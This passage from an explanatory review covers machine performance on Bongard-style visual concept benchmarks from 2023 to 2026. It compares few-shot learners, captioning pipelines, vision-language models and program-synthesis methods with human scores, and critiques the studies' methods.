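Because that score is so far below chance, a solver that always picked the *less* similar side would score 89.5%, almost as high as people, without identifying any concept. Models trained on the benchmark's own problems could in principle learn part of this trick, since the same procedure picked the training queries. Their scores suggest that they made little use of it, but the researchers did not test for it.

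The selection also affects how to interpret a low score. The query photographs are the ones an image encoder rated least typical of each concept, so people's accuracy on them doesn't show how large the gap between people and models would be with randomly chosen queries.

### Four kinds of solver in 2023

Wu and colleagues tested four families of solver, along with models that take images directly as input. The table gives the best result for each approach, in percent.

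| Solver | What decides the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot learner (SNAIL) | a network trained on 610 problems, using image features | 64.0 |
| Captions and GPT-4 | a language model that reads one caption per photograph | 63.8 |
| Neuro-symbolic method | logical rules applied to concepts taken from captions | 55.5 |
| GPT-4V | a vision-language model that sees all the photographs in one image | 54.0 |
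| Repeated questioning | ChatGPT, after asking a captioning model for more details | 49.3 |
| People | | 91.0 |

SNAIL is a few-shot learner that processes the labelled pictures and the query together. Its best version was also trained to write out the concept, which raised its score from 61.3% to 64.0%. Wu and colleagues write that SNAIL beats GPT-4 "on all measures", but in their own table GPT-4 leads by 67.3% to 66.1% on concepts of up to three words, and by 65.6% to 64.1% on concepts outside the commonsense group. Overall, the two differ by about one answer in 400.

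GPT-4 received captions instead of the photographs. A captioning model described each photograph separately, without access to the others, and could leave out the detail that mattered. In one problem about snow-covered branches, GPT-4 identified the right concept but misclassified the query image because the image's caption mentioned only the bird in the foreground.

The researchers tried to fix this by having the language model repeatedly ask follow-up questions about each photograph, which the captioner answered. This worked in an example they print, but across the test set it lowered ChatGPT's score from 58.8% with plain captions to 49.3%. The extra text evidently introduced more irrelevant or false details.

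The neuro-symbolic method had similar trouble. GPT-4 extracted concepts from the captions, and the program kept those found in at least four of the six positives. It then checked the photographs for concepts that the captions had missed, and repeated this until nothing changed. It called a query positive only if the query contained every concept on the final list, so one irrelevant concept could make it reject a positive query.

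GPT-4V received a single composite image with the positives in the top row, the negatives below them and the query at the bottom. Its score of 54.0% applies only to that early model and that layout. HyperAI's leaderboard *Visual Reasoning On Bongard Openworld* has since listed methods above the human score. The human score is also hard to assess, because Wu and colleagues call the participants amateurs but do not report how many took part.

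### Perception, reasoning and pretraining

From these results, Wu and colleagues concluded that "separately done perception and reasoning cannot beat Bongard-OpenWorld", however powerful the models. They argued that a photograph contains too much to put into words, so a captioner has to select details, and it can select them well only if it compares the photographs with one another.

The scores don't support this argument, plausible as it is. GPT-4 with separate captions did as well as SNAIL, which had trained on the task, and scored almost ten points higher than GPT-4V, which was given all the photographs together. The snow example shows that a bad caption can cause an error, but not that better captions would still be inadequate.

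One comparison does hold perception fixed. On identical captions from the model BLIP-2, GPT-4 scored 61.6% and ChatGPT 58.8%. On captions from BLIP-2's successor, InstructBLIP, which the researchers considered noisier, the scores were 63.8% and 51.4%. So the choice of language model mattered, especially with the InstructBLIP captions. The researchers did not run the opposite test, which would have given GPT-4 careful descriptions written by people. A high score would have indicated that most of the difficulty was in perception, and a low one would have supported the researchers' view.

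Wu and colleagues' evidence on pretraining is clearer, because they changed how the encoder was trained but kept the same learner. SNAIL scored 49.8% without pretraining, 58.5% after training on ImageNet's standard 1,000 categories, 60.5% with the full set of about 22,000, and 61.3% with OpenCLIP. Most of the gain came from having any pretraining, which is unsurprising given that the benchmark has only 610 training problems. They concluded that pretraining provides a foundation for solving the problems but is not enough on its own.

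They also tried OpenCLIP features on Bongard-HOI, where ProtoNet reached 71.3%. The earlier score of 58.3% came from a different encoder pretrained on ImageNet, so the pretraining data doesn't account for all of the 13-point gain. Still, ProtoNet, which only compares averages, beat the oracle by almost nine points, which suggests that pretraining could help much more than Jiang and colleagues' experiments had shown.

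On Bongard-OpenWorld, ProtoNet with OpenCLIP scored only 58.3%. Wu and colleagues attributed the difference to their free-form concepts. But Bongard-OpenWorld also had far fewer training problems, and its queries lay far from the images on their own side in CLIP's feature space. Running ProtoNet on the same problems with randomly chosen queries would have shown how much of the difference came from the concepts.

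## Results from 2023 to 2026: how far models caught up, and why

ProtoNet and most of the other few-shot learners in these tests encoded each picture separately from the rest of the problem. Raghuraman and colleagues argued in 2023 that this caused part of the learners' low scores. If all twelve photographs show a laptop and the concept is "reading a laptop", a person soon ignores the laptop and looks at what people are doing with it. An encoder that handles one photograph at a time can't do this, so the laptop still affects every comparison.

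### Support-set standardization

Their remedy rescales each feature separately:

f′ = (f − μ) / σ

Here μ is the feature's mean over the twelve support pictures, and σ is its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. The query goes through the same formula but is not used to calculate μ or σ. This step involves no training.

A made-up example with two features and two pictures per side shows the effect. The positives are (9, 1.0) and (11, 1.2), and the negatives are (10, 0.4) and (12, 0.2). Only the second feature separates the sides, but the first varies more, so it dominates the distances. A positive query at (10.2, 1.0) is 0.63 from the nearest negative and 0.82 from the nearest positive, so a solver that copies the label of the nearest picture labels it negative. Across the four pictures, the features have means of 10.5 and 0.7 and standard deviations of about 1.12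 and 0.41. After both features are standardized with these values, the query is 0.86 from the nearest positive and 1.47 from the nearest negative, so the solver labels it correctly.

Only the division affects the result in this example, because subtracting the same mean from every picture's feature list leaves the distances between the lists unchanged. Subtraction matters for solvers that compare the directions of two feature lists instead of the distance between them, as two of the three in the table do. Content common to all the pictures, such as the laptop, makes the lists point in similar directions, and subtracting the mean removes that shared content.

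The table gives accuracy in percent before and after standardization. The last column covers about 200 hand-drawn puzzles, including Bongard's own. A support vector machine draws the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two sides.

| Solver | Bongard-LOGO | Bongard-HOI | Hand-drawn puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest prototype | 67.1 → 73.0 | 68.9 → 71.1 | 57.5 → 57.8 |
| Support vector machine | 69.2 → 74.0 | 69.6 → 71.0 | 60.1 → 61.3 |
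| Nearest neighbours | 64.4 → 74.2 | 63.4 → 69.4 | 56.8 → 58.1 |

On Bongard-HOI, context was less clearly responsible. As a control, the researchers standardized features with the mean and standard deviation of the whole training set, which carry no information about the individual problem. This alone produced about half of the prototype solver's gain and raised the support vector machine to 71.2%, slightly above its score in the table. Only the nearest-neighbour solver depended heavily on the support set. For the prototype solver, the choice of encoder mattered more than standardization, since it scored 72.5% on unstandardized features with DINO instead of CLIP.

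SVM-Mimic, a network trained to predict a support vector machine's boundary, had the best scores. During training, the support vector machine computes the boundary from all the pictures in a problem, including the queries, but the network receives only some of the support pictures. To predict the same boundary, it must learn from other problems which boundaries are likely. It reached 75.3% on Bongard-LOGO and, with a CLIP encoder fine-tuned for few-shot learning, 76.4% on Bongard-HOI. That encoder already scored 74.4% on Bongard-HOI without SVM-Mimic or standardization.

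Raghuraman and colleagues report that the human "amateurs" in Nie and colleagues' study averaged 83.0% on Bongard-LOGO, almost eight points ahead of SVM-Mimic. But that average counts the amateurs' score on abstract problems once, while the models' averages count both abstract test sets. Counting the amateurs' abstract score twice lowers their average to 80.0%, less than five points ahead of SVM-Mimic. SVM-Mimic roughly matched the amateurs on abstract problems but was 15 points behind on free-form ones.

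According to Raghuraman and colleagues, Ruizhuo Song and Beiming Yuan's 2024 models, with larger encoders, averaged in the 80% range on Bongard-LOGO. Human amateurs scored about the same, while the human "experts" averaged 93%.

These results support part of Nie and colleagues' diagnosis. Standardization helped, and it is a crude form of context-dependent perception because it gives the same picture different features in different problems. But the weakness was limited to particular methods, and simple arithmetic removed some of it. Both findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that the low scores revealed a general lack of human cognition in pattern-recognition systems.

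### Wrong labels in Bongard-HOI

Raghuraman and colleagues also found many incorrect labels in Bongard-HOI. They cleaned the training set by hand, keeping a problem only if both queries clearly showed the object, the positive query showed the labelled interaction and the negative query did not. They also limited each interaction to 100 problems, so some of the problems they removed may have been sound. The cleaned set kept 2,196 of the 23,041 problems. Training on it raised SVM-Mimic's score only from 72.1% to 72.5%, so the errors in the training set did little harm.

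Errors in the test set matter more, because a correct answer to a mislabeled query is scored as a mistake. The researchers left that set unchanged so they could compare their scores with earlier ones, and they did not estimate how many of its labels are wrong. But wrong labels lower human scores too, and human accuracy was still about 89% with the problems that Jiang and colleagues had dropped included. Label errors therefore probably explain little of the 13-point gap between people and SVM-Mimic.

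### Describing each photograph first

In *Cognitive Paradigms for Evaluating VLMs on Visual Reasoning Task*, Vaishnav and Tammet (2025) got scores above 90% on Bongard-OpenWorld from a system with separate perception and reasoning. Wu and colleagues had concluded that no such system could beat the benchmark. Vaishnav and Tammet tested two vision-language models from 2024 with three procedures.

| Procedure | What the model does | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 |
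|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | receives all thirteen photographs together | 80.0 | 82.2 |
| Deductive | writes a short rule, then applies it to the query | 88.0 | 86.8 |
| Componential analysis | describes each photograph separately, then works only from the descriptions | 92.8 | 93.6 |

In componential analysis, the model first receives one photograph at a time and fills in a fixed form for each. The form covers the scene, living things and objects with their properties, activities, time of day and weather, colors and textures, mood, visible text, and a summary. The model then receives the thirteen completed forms, twelve of them labelled, and has to state a rule and classify the query.

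Wu and colleagues' combination of captions and GPT-4 used the same two steps and scored 63.8%. In componential analysis, the model still describes each photograph without access to the others, but the form covers so much that the description usually includes the relevant detail.

Prompt wording also made a large difference. In the direct procedure, GPT-4o scored 61.6% with a minimal prompt and 80.0% with one that asked for an analysis, a rule and a description of the query before the answer. GPT-4V's 54.0% in 2023 may therefore have understated what that model could do. GPT-4o's 65.0% on Bongard-LOGO may also be too low, because Raghuraman and colleagues asked for a one-word answer when they measured it in 2024. However, asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help on the few validation problems where they tried it.

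Both componential scores are higher than the 91.0% that Wu and colleagues reported for people, but Vaishnav and Tammet used the first 250 problems in the dataset, with two queries each, instead of the official 200 test problems, and did not test people on them. Even if people had answered the same problems, a lead of 2.6 points would be only 13 answers in 500, which could easily be due to chance. The scores are good evidence that the two models matched people on this benchmark, but not that they surpassed them.

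When both models misclassified the same query, the cause was usually an overly general rule. For the concept "a person playing a guitar", GPT-4o's rule was a person with an instrument, which also fit a negative. Of the 15 queries that both models got wrong, 12 were negatives.

### Whether descriptions or reasoning held back the weaker models

Vaishnav and Tammet also tested smaller open models, whose weights anyone can download. Most scored barely above chance with componential analysis. The researchers concluded that perception was the main obstacle, because these models did better when they received GPT-4o's rule and only had to apply it to the query. Pixtral-12B, for example, rose from 53.8% to 83.8%. But supplying the rule also removes the main reasoning step, which is finding the rule, so the test doesn't show whether perception or reasoning was the main obstacle.

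Another of their experiments does this better, and its result for Pixtral suggests the opposite. Qwen2.5-14B, a text-only language model, scored 90.5% when it worked from Pixtral's descriptions. The descriptions must have contained most of what a solver needed, so Pixtral failed mainly at using them. With GPT-4o's descriptions, Qwen2.5-14B scored only slightly higher, at 93.0%, while LLaVA-7B, a weaker reasoner, scored 80.6%.

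The two sets of descriptions probably cover different samples, since the percentages are consistent with 137 answers for Pixtral's descriptions and 499 for GPT-4o's. Small differences between the percentages therefore mean little, but the difference in samples is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 53.8% and 90.5%.

### Vision-language programs

If smaller models have trouble deriving a rule, an ordinary search program could do it for them. Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, in *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, tried this with five open models. One of their problems has the concept of a birthday cake with candles, and the method works as follows:

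1. The vision-language model lists objects, properties and actions that might matter, such as "birthday cake", "candles", "colorful" and "blow".
2. It records which of these appear in each picture.
3. A search program combines the words into logical rules and chooses the one that sorts the most support pictures correctly.

If several rules do equally well, the program prefers words that are common among the positives and rare among the negatives. The weight of a word is

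w = (n₊ / 6) × n₊ / (n₊ + n₋)

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives in which the model found it. A word found in all six positives and one negative has a weight of 6/7, or about 0.86. With ordinary prompting, a model proposed the rule "contains candle or candles", which is also true of one negative. The search found a rule that requires both a birthday cake and candles.

The design resembles Depeweg and colleagues' grammar, but a vision-language model replaces the hand-built image processing and supplies a new vocabulary for each problem. The method also tolerates false detections better than the Bongard-HOI oracle did, because it chooses the rule with the fewest errors.

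On Bongard-HOI, ordinary prompting gave scores from 59.8% to 69.0%. The programs improved all five models' scores, by between 3.6 and 17.2 points, and the best reached 77.7%. On Bongard-OpenWorld, they raised three models' scores and lowered two, and the highest score, 68.5%, came from ordinary prompting of Qwen3-VL-30B. Wüst and colleagues attributed the programs' mixed results partly to many annotation errors. A search program may find a rule that fits a mislabelled support picture but fails on the query, while a vaguely worded rule can still give the right answer. But annotation errors can't explain why all the scores were below 70%, because Gemini 2.0's answers matched the labels on 93.6% of Vaishnav and Tammet's queries.

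The researchers also tested GPT-5, but only on two other datasets. Their Bongard scores therefore come from fairly small open models, not the strongest models of 2026.

### Returning to the naming task

All the scores so far come from the classification task. For the naming task, *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2025 results of Wüst and colleagues on Bongard's problems 2 to 100. People solved about 47 of the 99 problems on average, and the five best people solved about 63. The best model, OpenAI's o1, worked from the pictures themselves and solved 43, slightly more than RF4's 41.

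"Human level" depends on the task. People sorted about nine in ten of the benchmarks' photographs correctly, but could name the rule for fewer than half of Bongard's drawn problems.

Langenfeld and colleagues raised the best model score to 51 in February 2026. Their system uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a vision-language model from Anthropic, to generate twelve possible rules for each problem. The prompts include the correct rules of three other problems as examples. For half of the generated rules, the examples come from the three preceding problems, because Bongard arranged his puzzles so that later ones build on earlier ones.

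The system then tests each proposed rule. It sets aside one picture from each side, and Claude writes Python programs that apply the rule to the other ten. In problem 11, which separates elongated figures from compact ones, a program can measure how close a figure is to a circle, but Claude can't easily guess the value at which "compact" begins, so it gives a range. An optimization procedure then tries 15 values to find the one that sorts the ten pictures best. If at least one program makes no more than one mistake, the best programs vote on the two pictures set aside. Otherwise, Claude reasons in words about which side each belongs on.

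Claude solved 44 problems without this system and 51 with it, and GPT-4o went from 24 to 31. The researchers did not report how many problems the system solves if it proposes twelve rules but chooses among them without programs, so some of the gain may come from proposing many rules rather than from the programs. Claude's 51 is above the human average but well below the 63 of the best five people.

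In another test, the researchers gave the models the correct rule and asked them only to classify the held-out pictures. Claude scored 83.5% by reasoning in words, 82.1% with programs, and 86.5% with both. It did better with programs on spatial problems and with words on problems about number. Since Claude did not have to find the rule, its errors must come from misperceiving the pictures or misapplying the rule.

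Other failures occurred earlier, when the system was proposing rules. In problem 75, a triangle lies on the concave side of an arc. The models did well on earlier problems about triangles and about concavity, but the system never proposed a rule that combined the two.

### Testing for memorization

Bongard's puzzles and their solutions have been public for decades, so a model may have learned the answers from its training data. Langenfeld and colleagues checked for this by swapping the positive and negative labels, which changed the rule. Claude's accuracy went from 83.5% to 83.8%, and GPT-4o's from 77.5% to 77.1%. They concluded that memorization does not fully explain the models' performance.

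The test shows that the models were not just remembering which pictures were on the left. But the researchers ran it on the task in which the model is given the rule, so it provides little evidence about whether Claude remembered any of the rules it named in the main experiment. A model that had memorized "triangles against quadrangles" as the answer to problem 6 would still be right after the sides were swapped. New pictures of the same concepts would be a better test, because a model could not recognize the puzzle from its drawings.

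### Bongard's concepts in realistic pictures

Bongard-RWR, by Mikołaj Małkiński and colleagues, is a set of 60 problems that use photographs to express the abstract concepts of hand-drawn puzzles. For example, a tree, a building and a standing person can all show "vertical". *Bongard-RWR+* (Pawlonka, Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025) expanded 54 of these into 5,400 problems with generated images. A vision-language model described each photograph, a language model wrote 15 variations on the description, and an image generator drew them. People then removed the images that did not show the concept. From the rest, the researchers assembled ten versions of each side and paired every left side with every right side, which made 100 problems from each original. The 5,400 problems therefore cover only 49 concepts.

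In one task, a model had to choose the correct concept from a list. The best of four open models, InternVL2.5, chose correctly in 91% of problems with two options but only 57% with sixteen. Pawlonka and colleagues took the drop as a sign that even the strongest model struggles with several wrong options, although some decline is inevitable as options are added. A model that had a 91% chance of rejecting each wrong option, independently of the others, would choose correctly from sixteen only about 24% of the time. The other models' results are clearer evidence of difficulty. Two of those models scored 19% with sixteen options, where guessing would give about 6%.

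The 2026 experiments with vision-language programs also included the original Bongard-RWR, which tests abstract concepts. With ordinary prompting, five open models scored between 58.6% and 69.0% on Bongard-HOI and Bongard-OpenWorld, but between 46.4% and 55.8% on Bongard-RWR, close to guessing. Programs raised the best Bongard-RWR score only to 58.3%. All three datasets use photographs, so unfamiliar line drawings can't fully explain why abstract concepts are difficult for these models.

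Photographs may even make an abstract concept harder to find because they contain so much else. In one Bongard-RWR problem, the positives show round objects. Qwen3-VL proposed that they show things associated with "abundance or surplus" and classified both queries as positive. When the same model only had to list what was in each picture, the search program found the word "round".
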